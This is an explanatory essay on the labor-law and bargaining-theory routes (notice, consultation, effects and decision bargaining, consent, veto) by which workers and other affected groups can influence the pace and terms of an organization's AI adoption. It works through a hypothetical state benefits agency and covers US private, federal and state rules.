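# Giving Affected Groups a Say over AI Deployment Without a Veto on Adoption

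## Ways of having a say, from being told to being able to refuse

An organization usually decides alone to start using an AI system, and the decision changes the jobs, incomes or treatment of people who had no part in it. Office workers may find software doing half their tasks, and an actor may find that a studio can generate her voice. Law, contracts and administrative custom offer such groups several ways of having a say. These range from a right to be told what is coming to a veto, which is the power to stop adoption by refusing agreement, leaving the organization no lawful way to go ahead. Adoption here means the decision to use an AI system at all, while implementation means putting the adopted system to work, which may happen months later. Many institutions leave adoption to the employer or public body but oblige it to deal with the affected people over implementation. Whether that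 limited say changes how fast AI arrives, and on what terms, depends first on what those people can insist on.

A hypothetical state benefits agency with 100 clerks and several thousand claimants buys an AI system to process applications. The software will read the forms, check them against the eligibility rules and draft decisions, work the clerks now do by hand. The agency plans to switch the system on some months after signing the purchase contract. The clerks have a union, and the state requires the agency to bargain with it but forbids the clerks to strike. The claimants have no organization. The two groups want some of the same things, such as a person who checks the software's refusals, but a system that halves the waiting time may please the claimants and eliminate clerks' jobs.

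### Bargaining, strikes and arbitration

Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union that represents a group of employees. If it succeeds, the two sides sign a contract that sets pay, hours and other conditions for a term of years. In the American private sector, the National Labor Relations Act governs bargaining, and a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces the Act. According to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, both sides must meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith over wages, hours, safety practices and other "mandatory subjects", but neither has to concede anything. Good faith means keeping an open mind and sincerely trying to find common ground. The Board infers it from conduct, such as whether the employer sent someone with authority to make decisions.

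The U.S. Supreme Court held in *H. K. Porter v. NLRB* (1970) that the Board may make the two sides negotiate but may not make either accept a particular term. The Board had found that a company was refusing in bad faith to deduct union dues from wages, and had ordered it to grant the union a contract clause providing for the deduction.

Negotiation can therefore fail, and the point at which it has failed is called impasse. Clark (2026) notes in *Collective Bargaining Impasse* that the Act does not define the term; its meaning comes from Board rulings in cases where unions accused employers of declaring impasse in bad faith. Before impasse, an employer must normally maintain the status quo on any mandatory subject. After impasse, a private employer may put its last offer into effect. A union that thinks the employer declared impasse too soon can file a charge, and if the Board agrees, the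 employer must resume bargaining.

A strike is a collective refusal to work. Federal law protects it in private employment, but most public employees have no such right. According to NEA's *The Legal Landscape of Public-Sector Strikes* (2025), a legal overview from the largest American teachers' union, 36 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, prohibit public-sector strikes. In 12 other states such strikes are not unlawful in themselves, but unions must often first go through mediation and fact-finding, in which a fact-finder examines the dispute and reports on it. Penalties for an illegal strike include dismissal for the employee and loss of bargaining status for the union. Most states count slowdowns and refusals to do particular tasks as strikes, so benefits clerks who agreed among themselves not to open new software could be striking illegally even if they kept doing the rest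 of their work.

Arbitration is a binding ruling by a neutral person, usually on whether an employer has broken the contract. In some public-sector systems, arbitrators also decide the terms of a new contract, as a substitute for strikes. In Minnesota, for example, public employees may strike only if the employer has refused binding arbitration or will not comply with the award, according to OnLabor's *How Different States Respond to Public Sector Labor Unrest*, an undated survey of state laws.

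Management rights are the matters that law or contract leaves to the employer alone to decide. Employers often ask for a clause that lists them. One such clause, at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *NLRB v. American National Insurance* (1952), named promotions, discipline and work scheduling as management's responsibility and kept them out of arbitration. If the clerks' contract had such a clause naming new technology, their union would start from a much weaker position.

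### Six entitlements in order of strength

**Notice** obliges the adopter to tell people what it is going to do. The adopter still decides everything alone and does not have to act on their objections. The clerks would get a memo before the system is switched on, and the claimants perhaps a line on the application form. Even notice can fail in practice. *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023), a chapter of the OECD's yearly employment report, describes AI arriving through updates to software that a workplace already has. The employer then may not regard it as a new technology, and no one tells the staff.

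Under **consultation**, the adopter must also ask for people's views, but it still decides alone. It records any disagreement and continues the project. The agency might survey its clerks about the errors they expect and hold a public hearing for claimants.

The classic criticism of this arrangement comes from Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Sherry Arnstein had advised the federal government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a program to rebuild poor neighborhoods, and she ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave citizens over the result. The lowest two of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are participation in name only. She groups the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because people may hear and speak, and in placation may sit on boards and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three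 rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, citizens negotiate with officials or outvote them.

Arnstein describes one consultation that gave residents little real say. Officials in New Haven, Connecticut, drew up a grant proposal without the residents, then called a large meeting and asked for a show of hands on each component, beginning with whether people favored a health clinic. In Denver, by contrast, residents changed the plan. Planners there had assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops gave credit and cashed welfare checks, and the planners replaced the education program with new credit institutions. Consultation can therefore change a plan when the people consulted know something the planners do not, but planners face no consequence for ignoring them. Arnstein chose her cases to illustrate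 a typology that she called provocative, so they do not establish how often either outcome occurs.

**Effects bargaining**, which public-sector lawyers also call impact bargaining, is the first of these arrangements in which the adopter has to negotiate. The employer still makes the decision alone, but it must bargain over how the decision affects employees. The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* says that a private employer may change the "scope and direction" of its enterprise without bargaining over the change, but must bargain over the effects. The employer must also give the union the information it needs to bargain. If the parties reach impasse, a private employer may impose its offer, while a public employer may first have to go through any mediation, fact-finding or arbitration its state requires.

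The benefits agency's purchase would stand. The union could negotiate over retraining, which clerks move to other work, and whether the agency may discipline a clerk for approving a wrong draft. It could also ask for the agency's staffing forecasts. Claimants would have no part in the negotiations, because the agency owes this duty only to employees and their union. They might still gain incidentally. For example, a rule that a clerk must read every refusal before it goes out would protect both clerks' jobs and claimants' benefits, and the union could press for it as a matter of workload, but the union has no similar reason to press for refusal letters in plain English.

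**Decision bargaining** extends the duty to bargain to adoption itself. The employer may not act until the parties agree or reach impasse, and in the meantime the union can propose a smaller trial, a different product or no system at all. It is not a veto, because the employer may normally proceed after a true impasse. The clerks get a hearing before the agency has spent its money, when changing course is still cheap, but the claimants gain no additional say. It is often legally hard to determine whether a particular AI purchase requires decision bargaining or only effects bargaining.

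**Consent over one's own data or likeness** belongs to each person separately. The adopter may not use a person's records, voice or face without her agreement, but if she refuses, the project can go on without them. A clerk with this right could stop the agency from training the software on recordings of her work. A claimant could keep his file out of the training data or, under a broader right, ask for a human to process his application. Consent is stronger than bargaining in that a refusal is final, but its scope is much narrower. If all 100 clerks refused, the agency could still buy a system that the vendor had trained elsewhere, and the clerks would have no say over their jobs.

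Consent can also be weaker in practice than in law. Cazes points out that even in countries where employers are supposed to ask, the imbalance of power at work can make it hard for employees to refuse. This worry applies at least as strongly to a claimant who needs the money this month and suspects that asking for a human would mean a longer wait.

**A veto** means the adopter cannot go ahead unless the other party agrees. The clerks would have one if the law required their union's agreement before the agency could automate any application, and the claimants would have one if a council they elected had to approve the system. In practice a veto can be partial. The Philadelphia residents' organization that Arnstein describes held five of eleven seats on the local Model Cities committee, and no plan could go to the city council until the committee had settled its differences with the residents.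 But federal law still gave the council the final decision.

A union contract can also give workers a veto for a few years, which the duty to bargain does not itself do. Under the private-sector rules that the NLRB sets out, an employer may not modify a contract during its term without the union's consent. If a similar state rule covered the agency, and the clerks' contract already promised that a clerk would decide every application, the agency would need the union's consent to change that before the contract expired.

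### Why a duty to bargain is neither a property rule nor a liability rule

Lawyers have a general vocabulary for the difference between a right to refuse and a right to payment. It comes from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. A property rule protects an entitlement if anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts; the seller, in their words, has a "veto" when the offer is too low. A liability rule protects it if someone else may take or destroy it by paying a value that a court or other public body sets. The holder may protest that she would have asked for more, but the protest does not help her. (An inalienable entitlement, their remaining category, is one that the holder may not sell at all.)

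Their example is Guidacres, a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values his parcel at $8,000, which makes the whole tract worth $8 million to them. A neighboring town of 100,000 people wants a park there, and each citizen would pay $100, which adds up to $10 million. A sale would leave everyone better off by sharing the $2 million gain. But each owner can refuse to sell, and may guess that the town would pay more than $8,000 for his parcel. If enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the total price passes $10 million and the town gets no park. A liability rule, which lets the town buy the land at a fixed price without the owners' consent, prevents holdouts but risks underpaying an owner who really is attached to his land.

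Under a property rule in the clerks' favor, the agency would have to buy their agreement before it automated anything, at whatever price they would accept. Under a liability rule, it could install the system at once and pay each displaced clerk a sum fixed by law. A duty to bargain is neither kind of rule, because the clerks cannot refuse for good and no outside body puts a value on what they lose. The agency must negotiate honestly, but it can end up paying little or nothing beyond what it chose to offer, unless state law sends the dispute to an arbitrator with power to set terms.

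*The Law and Economics of Collective Bargaining* (Wachter and Cohen, 1988) therefore adds a further category for labor law, the "bargaining rule", which applies to the mandatory subjects. Subjects outside the duty to bargain fall under a property rule. For a management decision, the firm holds that property right, so it need not discuss the matter, and workers who want to stop the decision must offer something in exchange. On this account, in effects bargaining the agency's decision to buy the software falls under a property rule, while the purchase's effects on the clerks fall under a bargaining rule.

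A liability rule would guarantee the clerks some money but give them no voice in the plan, whereas the bargaining rule gives them a voice without guaranteeing any money. The agency faces negotiations of uncertain length, but not the full Guidacres problem, because impasse limits how long a union can hold out for a share of the gains.

### Three settings

The clerks would look to public-sector labor law, which varies by state. The Economic Policy Institute's *States that ban or limit collective bargaining rights for government workers*, which covers 2020 to early 2024, classifies 27 states and the District of Columbia as requiring bargaining over pay with ordinary state employees, 13 as permitting it and 10 as banning it. These figures are only a rough guide to bargaining over technology, but a union barred from negotiating wages is unlikely to have much say over software. Where there is a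 duty to bargain, management often keeps the decision to adopt a technology, and the union bargains over its effects.

Unions in film, television and advertising have written AI terms into their contracts, and the main right these terms give is consent. A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of an identifiable performer's voice or body. Under the 2025 commercials contracts of SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, a company needs the performer's consent before it creates a replica and informed consent before it uses one, as SAG-AFTRA's *Important Commercials Contracts Voting Information* explains. The union's members ratified a four-year film and television contract in 2026, with 91.4% in favor according to Screen Daily. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that this contract also covers synthetic performers,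 which are AI-generated characters that replicate no particular actor. Because there is no individual whose consent a company could seek for such a character, the union has had to look for another kind of say.

Participatory technology assessment is an organized process in which lay citizens or affected people study a technology and give advice on it. It needs neither an employer nor a union. In one well-known form, the consensus conference, a small panel questions experts and then writes recommendations. The process counts as consultation on the ladder of entitlements, and it reaches placation at best on Arnstein's ladder whenever the authorities remain free to judge the advice. Still, it is the only one of the three settings with a natural place for the claimants. The benefits agency could bring twenty of them together for several weekends, let them question the vendor and the clerks, and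 publish their recommendations on appeals or the wording of a refusal. The agency would then decide what to do with those recommendations.

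## What leverage over pace and terms consists of

Leverage is the ability to obtain a pace or terms of deployment that the adopter would not have chosen unprompted. Suppose the benefits agency bargains with the clerks' union and then promises to retrain forty clerks. The promise is evidence of leverage only if the agency would not have made it without a duty to deal with anyone.

This follows Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power*, by which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway, but a policeman who makes them turn when they would have gone straight does. Dahl measured power by how much A changes the probability that B acts. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance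 once the teacher threatens to fail him, the teacher's power over his reading is 0.98. By the same measure, if the agency had a 60% chance of retraining its clerks without the duty to bargain, and a 90% chance with it, the duty contributes 0.3. Counting retraining clauses in signed contracts would greatly overstate the union's influence, because the count includes retraining the agency would have done anyway.

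Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, discuss the suggestion that people who get what they want without trying are lucky rather than powerful. The difference matters once the interests of the union and the agency diverge. While the software is unreliable, the agency may want a clerk to read every refusal as much as the union does. If the error rate falls and the agency loses interest in the check, a union that was only lucky will lose the check.

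Counting concessions can also understate leverage. An agency that expects to bargain may soften its plan before the first meeting, so the union then seems to win little in negotiations. The agency's opening offer is therefore a poor baseline.

Leverage can affect whether the agency adopts a system, how fast, and on what terms. A four-month delay before the original plan goes ahead changes only the pace, and a retraining program may change only the terms. Leverage can also prevent adoption, even without a veto. If a system would save $7.2 million and cost $7 million, an agency that expected to concede $350,000 to the union would not buy it.

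### Sources of leverage short of refusal

**Delay** gives the union leverage because the agency saves nothing until it uses the software. While the agency has to maintain the status quo, it pays clerks to do by hand what it bought the system to do, so it will give something up to start sooner. State law and the contract determine how long it must wait. The union does not have to strike in the meantime. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) covers 5,002 American contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each involving at least 1,000 workers. Strikes occurred in 10% of them. Another 47% had a holdout instead, in which members kept working under the expired contract while talks continued. The median holdout lasted 32 days. A later chapter, *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (Cramton and Tracy, 2002), notes that more efficient work rules may have to wait for a settlement,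 which makes a holdout costly for the employer. New software could easily involve such changes. The chapter adds that its model fits private-sector bargaining best, so it applies less closely to the benefits agency.

**Cooperation from staff** matters because employers depend on it and, as Cramton and Tracy note, it is hard to write into a contract, unlike pay. During a holdout, workers can "work to rule", doing exactly what the contract requires and nothing more. A clerk who knows that the software always misreads one employer's payslips can tell the people installing it, or say nothing. Because most states count slowdowns as strikes, clerks can safely withhold only help that they do not owe. This leverage is greatest during installation and may fade as the software learns to handle unusual cases.

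Quitting is another way to withhold help. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, in which dissatisfied customers or members leave, from voice, in which they stay and try to change things. The possibility of exit can make an organization listen, but if leaving is very easy, the people who care most may go first, and fewer will remain to push for change. Exit also puts pressure on an organization only if the organization loses by it. A clerk who resigns while the agency is installing the software leaves it with one less person who can correct the errors, but one who resigns after the agency has decided to cut staff may save it a severance payment. Claimants have only voice, because they cannot get the same benefit from another agency.

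**Expected penalties** give the agency a reason to obey the duty to bargain. The expected penalty is the amount the agency might have to pay multiplied by the chance that it will have to pay. An agency that cares only about its average loss would spend up to $150,000 to avoid a 30% chance of a $500,000 fine.

**Information** helps the union decide what to ask for. In Cramton and Tracy's model, only the firm knows how much a settlement is worth to it, and it gains by appearing to have little to offer. The union learns that value through a dispute, because a firm that values a deal highly settles early, while one that values it less holds out for a lower wage. If the clerks' union can see the agency's savings forecast, it may learn what a settlement is worth to the agency without a dispute.

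**Publicity** gives an adopter that answers to voters, readers or customers more to lose by going ahead. American journalists' unions have obtained clauses that require journalists to oversee AI-assisted output and that limit how employers may direct its use, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Members organized internally, ran public campaigns such as "Journalists, Not Robots" at Politico and in some cases went on strike. Because they combined publicity with other tactics, the clauses do not show what publicity achieves alone. But claimants can use publicity without a union, since a news report about a wrongly refused applicant embarrasses the agency even if it owed the applicant no hearing.

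### What each source is worth

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) offered a way to put these sources on one scale. He asked how two rational people would divide the gains from an agreement, and named negotiation between an employer and a union as an example. He assumed that the two are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He required that there be no other deal both would prefer, that a symmetrical situation give both the same, and that ruling out deals they would not have chosen leave the result unchanged. Only the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains meets these conditions, where each side measures its gain from what it would get if talks failed. If they can pay each other in money, and each values an extra dollar about the same however much it has already gained, both end up with the same money profit.

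The benefits agency has already paid for its system, which will save $200,000 a month for 36 months, or $7.2 million in all. A dispute would cost the union $100,000. If talks fail, the agency implements the system after any lawful delay and concedes nothing, and it never recovers the savings it missed while waiting. L stands for the agency's loss if there is no deal, and T for the value of the concession it makes if there is one. By agreeing, the agency gains L − T. The union gains T + $100,000, because it receives the concession and avoids the cost of the dispute. Nash's solution makes the two gains equal:

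L − T = T + $100,000, and therefore T = (L − $100,000) / 2.

With a lawful delay of four months, L is $800,000 and T is $350,000. The table gives the other cases.

| What the agency can do without a deal | Its loss, L | Concession, T | T if the system also costs the clerks $50,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the union has a veto | $7,200,000 | $3,550,000 | $4,450,000 |
| Start after four months | $800,000 | $350,000 | $450,000 |
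| Start after one month | $200,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Ignore the duty, with a 30% chance of a $500,000 penalty | $150,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Start lawfully at once | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the last row the formula gives minus $50,000, which would mean the union pays the agency. The union can drop the matter instead, so the concession is zero. A veto is worth about ten times as much as a four-month delay. A four-month delay is worth seven times as much as a one-month delay, because the cost of a dispute cancels half of what the union would otherwise gain from a one-month delay.

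The first set of concessions leaves out what the clerks lose from the system. If lost jobs and hours cost them $50,000 a month, each month of delay saves them that amount, so they have less reason to settle quickly, and the figures for delay and the veto rise. The penalty figure stays the same because an agency that ignores the duty starts using the system at once, and the clerks bear the full loss with or without a deal. That loss is $1.8 million over 36 months. The concession under a veto would more than cover it, but the concession under a four-month delay would cover only a quarter. The penalty row is also calculated as if the money goes to the state. If it went to the clerks as back pay, the union would have less to fear from a dispute, and T would be $100,000 rather than $25,000.

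Nash's original setting fits a veto better than a duty to bargain, because it assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, whereas the agency can eventually act alone. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. If talks fail, the agency faces the lawful delay, so the calculation uses that delay as the agency's no-deal point. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that a realistic exchange of offers leads to Nash's result if the modeler chooses the no-deal point properly and the parties lose very little by haggling.

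Their work builds on a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two sides take turns making offers and each refusal causes delay. A version with a deadline shows the reasoning. The agency and the union take turns making an offer at the start of each of the four months of delay, with the agency going first. The dispute costs the union $25,000 a month. In the fourth month the union can ask for $200,000, which is what the agency would lose by waiting. In the third, the agency needs to offer only $175,000, because holding out for $200,000 would cost the union another $25,000. In the second month the union can ask for $375,000. Both sides can work this out beforehand, so in the first month the agency offers $350,000, the same figure as Nash's, and the union accepts.

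Rubinstein's own model has no deadline. He found that if both sides would rather have money sooner than later, then under fairly general conditions there is a single rational outcome. They agree immediately, and the more patient side gets more (see the survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). A union whose members fear dismissal next month is the less patient side. If it discounted the future at twice the agency's rate, it would get a third of the joint gain rather than half. The two sides together save $900,000 by avoiding the four-month dispute, so that split would cut the concession from $350,000 to $200,000.

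The survey is also relevant to how penalties and delay interact. One side's option to walk away from the talks affects the bargain only if it is better for that side than the deal it would otherwise get. An agency that faces a four-month delay expects to concede $350,000. If it can walk out and break the duty at an expected cost of $150,000, it will do so unless the union lowers its demand to $150,000. (The table's figure of $25,000 is lower because it is based on the agency breaking the duty whenever talks fail, rather than leaving lawful talks to do so.) On this reasoning, the expected penalty would have to be at least $350,000 for the union to keep the full value of the delay. With a 30% chance of enforcement, the fine would have to be nearly $1.2 million.

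### Where the premises can fail

The arithmetic treats the concession as a sum that can take any value, but some issues seem to allow only a yes or a no, such as whether a clerk or the software decides an application. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the costs. It doubted that indivisible issues were often the reason, because the parties can usually add a payment, link the issue to another or take turns. The agency could also split the decision by letting the software approve applications and leaving refusals to clerks. Powell (2006) argued that issues that look indivisible are really commitment problems, in which a party cannot be trusted to keep its side of a bargain. Labor contracts are less exposed to this problem than treaties because an arbitrator can enforce them, but only until they expire.

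A public agency may also lack the authority to pay cash for the union's cooperation, in which case the two sides have to trade terms. Their gains then no longer need to be equal, as Nash's barter example shows. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. Trading terms can suit both sides when they value them differently. The agency gives up little by promising no layoffs for two years if it expects enough clerks to retire, but that promise may be worth a lot to a clerk with a mortgage.

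Poor information does more damage. The union might ask for $350,000 because it believes the software saves $200,000 a month. If the true figure is $50,000, the agency loses only $200,000 by waiting four months, so it will refuse. The union has reason to doubt the agency's figure, because the agency would also claim low savings if they were high. Fearon considers private information, combined with a motive to misrepresent it, one of the two main reasons rational parties end up in conflicts that hurt both sides. In Cramton and Tracy's model, more uncertainty about the employer's gains leads to more and longer disputes. With AI, the agency may not know the savings either, since they depend on how often the software is wrong about unusual cases. If both sides are equally ignorant, they can agree on conditional terms, such as new talks if successful appeals double. With a fixed sum, one side would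 lose money if the estimate was wrong.

Falling AI prices can reduce the adopter's loss from delay, although bargaining theorists often assume that the gains from a deal shrink while the parties argue. If the agency can still renegotiate its purchase, and waiting four months would save it $300,000 on a better system, its loss from delay falls from $800,000 to $500,000 and the concession falls to $200,000. Delay can also cost the agency more if the system quickly becomes more useful, because the system would then save more each month.

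The agency and the union will also negotiate again, so the union might spend $100,000 on a dispute it expects to lose to make the agency take its next objection seriously. In a single negotiation, a threat to do this is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt the union too. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated dealings. But continued contact makes the outcome harder to predict. In Busch and Wen's (1995) *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the two sides' payoffs during a dispute depend on how both behave, and there can be many possible outcomes instead of Rubinstein's single one. Clerks can choose how helpful to be during talks, and managers can choose how strict to be, so $350,000 is better read as a benchmark than as a forecast.

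The two-party model leaves out competition between adopters. The benefits agency has no rivals, but a newspaper or a film studio does. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than would be best for them jointly, because each ignores the harm its automation does to the others through the product market. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can reduce this excess but cannot remove it, even if negotiation costs nothing, because the other firms take no part in the bargaining. An agreement among all the firms would address the harm they do to each other, but each firm would do better by staying out of it.

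## Which AI decisions must be bargained and which only their effects

The clerks' union can use delay to win concessions only on subjects that the agency has a duty to bargain over. American law has different rules for private companies, federal agencies, and state or local governments on whether an employer must bargain over the purchase of software or only over its effects. Courts and labor boards worked out most of these rules in disputes that didn't involve AI.

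### Private employers

The precedent most useful to unions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964). Fibreboard employed unionized maintenance workers at a plant in Emeryville, California. In July 1959, four days before their contract expired, the company told the union that it would hand the maintenance work to an outside contractor and that negotiating a new contract would be pointless. It expected to save about $225,000 a year because the contractor had promised a smaller workforce, lower fringe benefits and less overtime. On July 31 the company dismissed the workers, and the contractor's employees took over.

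The Court held that Fibreboard should have bargained over the decision itself. The National Labor Relations Act requires bargaining over "terms and conditions of employment", and the Court thought those words plainly covered dismissals that result from contracting out. The company had replaced one group of workers with another to do the same work in the same plant under similar conditions, without changing its basic operation or planning any capital investment. Its aim was to cut labor costs, which employers and unions had long negotiated over. The Act entitled the union to try to find a cheaper way of doing the work, whether or not it was likely to succeed. The Court upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay but limited the ruling to this type of contracting out.

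Justice Potter Stewart, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but wrote separately to keep the ruling narrow. He wrote that it did not cover decisions to invest in labor-saving machinery or close a business, which "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control" even when they end people's jobs. His opinion did not bind later courts, but an employer that adopts AI can quote it with almost no changes.

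The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) moved the law toward Stewart's position. First National Maintenance supplied cleaners to a Brooklyn nursing home, which reimbursed its labor costs and paid a weekly fee. After the fee fell from $500 to $250, the company found it was losing money there and gave up the contract in the summer of 1977. It gave its roughly 35 workers at the home three days' notice of their dismissal. They had recently elected a union, which asked for a delay to negotiate, but the company refused.

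The Court reasoned that choices about advertising, product design or financing affect employment only indirectly, while the order of layoffs, production quotas and work rules almost entirely concern the employer-employee relationship. Ending the nursing home contract was harder to classify because it eliminated jobs, but the company's only concern was whether the contract made money. For such decisions, the Court required bargaining only if the benefit to labor relations and the bargaining process outweighed the burden on the business.

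The Court found that the burden was greater in this case. It thought a union would mostly use talks about a closing to delay or stop it, and could already offer concessions and alternatives in effects bargaining, while the employer might need speed, flexibility or secrecy. The company therefore had no duty to bargain over ending the contract. No one disputed that it had to bargain over the effects, and the Court added that this bargaining must take place "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the balancing test considered management's interests but not the workers'.

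Neither case settles what happens with AI. In a footnote to *First National Maintenance*, the Court left automation for later cases to decide on their particular facts. Since then, according to *Subcontracting and the Duty to Bargain*, an article that argues for a broad duty, many employers have had to bargain over subcontracting only when the decision was based on labor costs. By that standard, a company that buys AI to do the same work with fewer people must bargain over the purchase, but one that uses AI to invent a new product need not. The standard is harder to apply to an insurer that wants both to settle claims in minutes rather than days and to halve its claims staff. Two NLRB rulings on automated printing required bargaining where the nature of the work stayed the same, but both predate *First National Maintenance* (1981).

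### Federal employees

For federal employees, Congress wrote much of the line into a statute. The Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) decides what federal agencies must bargain over, much as the NLRB does for private companies. It applies section 7106 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, reproduced in FLRA's *The Statute*, which divides the subjects as follows:

- Subsection (a)(1) reserves to management the agency's mission, budget, organization, number of employees and internal security practices.
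- Subsection (a)(2) reserves the authority to hire, assign, direct, lay off and discipline employees, to assign work, to contract it out, to choose among candidates for a position, and to act in emergencies.
- Subsection (b)(1) allows negotiation, if the agency chooses, over the numbers, types and grades of employees assigned to a unit or project, and over "the technology, methods, and means of performing work".
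- Subsection (b)(2) allows negotiation over the procedures that managers will follow when they use their reserved authority.
- Subsection (b)(3) allows negotiation over "appropriate arrangements" for employees whom the use of that authority harms.

If the benefits agency were federal, it could refuse to discuss whether to buy the software, because federal agencies have to negotiate over technology only if they choose to. That choice may depend on who is president. *How does the EO 14003 direction to bargain over permissive subjects*, guidance from the government's personnel office (OPM), explains that President Biden's Executive Order 14003 directed agency heads to elect to negotiate over all the (b)(1) subjects. Another president can leave agencies free to refuse. Agencies must bargain over procedures and appropriate arrangements whether or not they want to, so for federal employees who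 still have bargaining rights, most of what a union can insist on about AI has to fit under one of those two headings.

*National Association of Government Employees, Local R14-87 and Kansas Army National Guard* (1986), an FLRA decision, addressed what makes an arrangement appropriate. The union and local managers had agreed on a rule for civilian technicians demoted in a reduction in force, the federal term for cutting positions. If a technician's old job became vacant and the agency decided to fill it, the job would go to the qualified person with the highest retention standing, a ranking based on performance and length of service. The agency head rejected the rule because it took away management's right to choose who would fill the job.

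The FLRA had ruled out arrangements that directly interfered with a management right, but a federal appeals court rejected that approach in 1983. The court reasoned that because subsection (a) is "subject to" subsection (b), Congress must have expected some interference, and only excessive interference would make an arrangement inappropriate. The FLRA adopted this excessive-interference test in the Kansas case and explained how it would apply it.

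The union must first show that its proposal is an arrangement for employees whom a management decision harms. It has to identify the management right involved, the actual or foreseeable harm, and how the proposal would prevent or compensate for that harm. The FLRA then weighs employees' needs against managers' needs. It considers factors such as how serious the harm is, whether the circumstances were within the employees' control, how much managerial judgment the proposal would leave intact, whether the burden on management is out of proportion to the benefit, and how the proposal would affect government efficiency.

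The technicians won on these factors. Demotion was about the worst thing that could happen to a federal employee short of removal, and they had done nothing to cause it. The burden on management was insubstantial because the agency still decided whether to fill a vacancy, and the person it would have to promote had already done the job acceptably. Another clause in the same contract, which required seven days' notice of certain schedule changes, failed because it conflicted with a government-wide regulation. Such a conflict puts a proposal outside the duty to bargain, however reasonable the proposal is.

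A similar rule giving clerks displaced by AI the first claim on vacancies they are qualified for would have a good chance of passing the test. A rule that a clerk must decide every application throughout the contract would probably fail, because it would leave managers almost no discretion over how the work is done. Some proposals that unions care about still fail. In *NTEU, Chapter 337* (2026), the FLRA held that a proposed remote-work program affected management's right to direct employees and was not an appropriate arrangement, so the agency had no duty to bargain over it.

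An agency that thinks a proposal falls outside its duty to bargain can say so, and the union then has to take the dispute to the FLRA. According to the FLRA's *Negotiability Guide* (2026), the union first needs the agency's position in writing. If it asks and gets no answer within ten days, it may file a petition anyway. If it gets a written answer, it must file within fifteen days, and the FLRA cannot extend that deadline.

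### California and Washington State

California's Public Employment Relations Board (PERB) decides case by case which subjects are negotiable. Under its test for schools, from its 1981 decision in *Anaheim Union High School District*, a subject that the statute does not list is negotiable if it meets three conditions. It must be logically and reasonably related to wages, hours or another listed term of employment. It must matter enough to both sides that conflict is likely and negotiation is a suitable way to resolve the conflict. Bargaining over it must not significantly reduce the managerial freedom that the employer needs to carry out its mission.

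For cities and counties, the California Supreme Court set out a slightly different sequence in *Claremont Police Officers Association v. City of Claremont* (2006). An employer has no duty to bargain unless its action has a significant and adverse effect on wages, hours or working conditions. If it does, the employer must bargain, except when the effect comes from a fundamental managerial or policy decision. In that case, it must bargain only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs its need to decide freely, a test close to the federal balancing test of 1981. The Claremont officers lost at the first step because the court considered filling in a short form after traffic stops too small an imposition.

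An employer that does not have to bargain over a decision must still bargain over its reasonably foreseeable effects on negotiable subjects. AI could have many such effects. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tool and Technology and the Duty to Bargain*, advice from a law firm that represents public employers, Hughes (2024) expects that agencies will have to negotiate over new training requirements and the use of AI to monitor conduct and productivity. Hughes bases this on earlier PERB decisions about training and monitoring. If the decision is management's alone, the agency may ask the union to specify which subjects it wants to negotiate.

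Washington State has different bargaining rules for state and local employees. Under its 2002 civil service law, the Personnel System Reform Act, state employers may not bargain over certain management rights, including the use of technology. A Washington state agency therefore cannot choose to negotiate about software, as a federal agency can, even if its managers would like the clerks' advice. The Public Employees' Collective Bargaining Act, which covers cities and counties, has no such prohibition. Under that law, the state's labor commission decides whether a subject predominantly affects wages, hours and working conditions or something "at the core of entrepreneurial or union control", language that echoes Justice Stewart's. The Washington State Legislature's *HB 1622* (2025) describes both laws in a committee report on a bill to require both groups of employers to bargain over AI that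 affects working conditions.

Two clerks with the same tasks and software could therefore have quite different rights if one worked for the state and the other for a county. But the prohibition applies to the use of technology, and severance pay and workload are not obviously part of that subject, so a state employees' union could argue that it may still bargain over them.

### How little the labor boards have decided about AI

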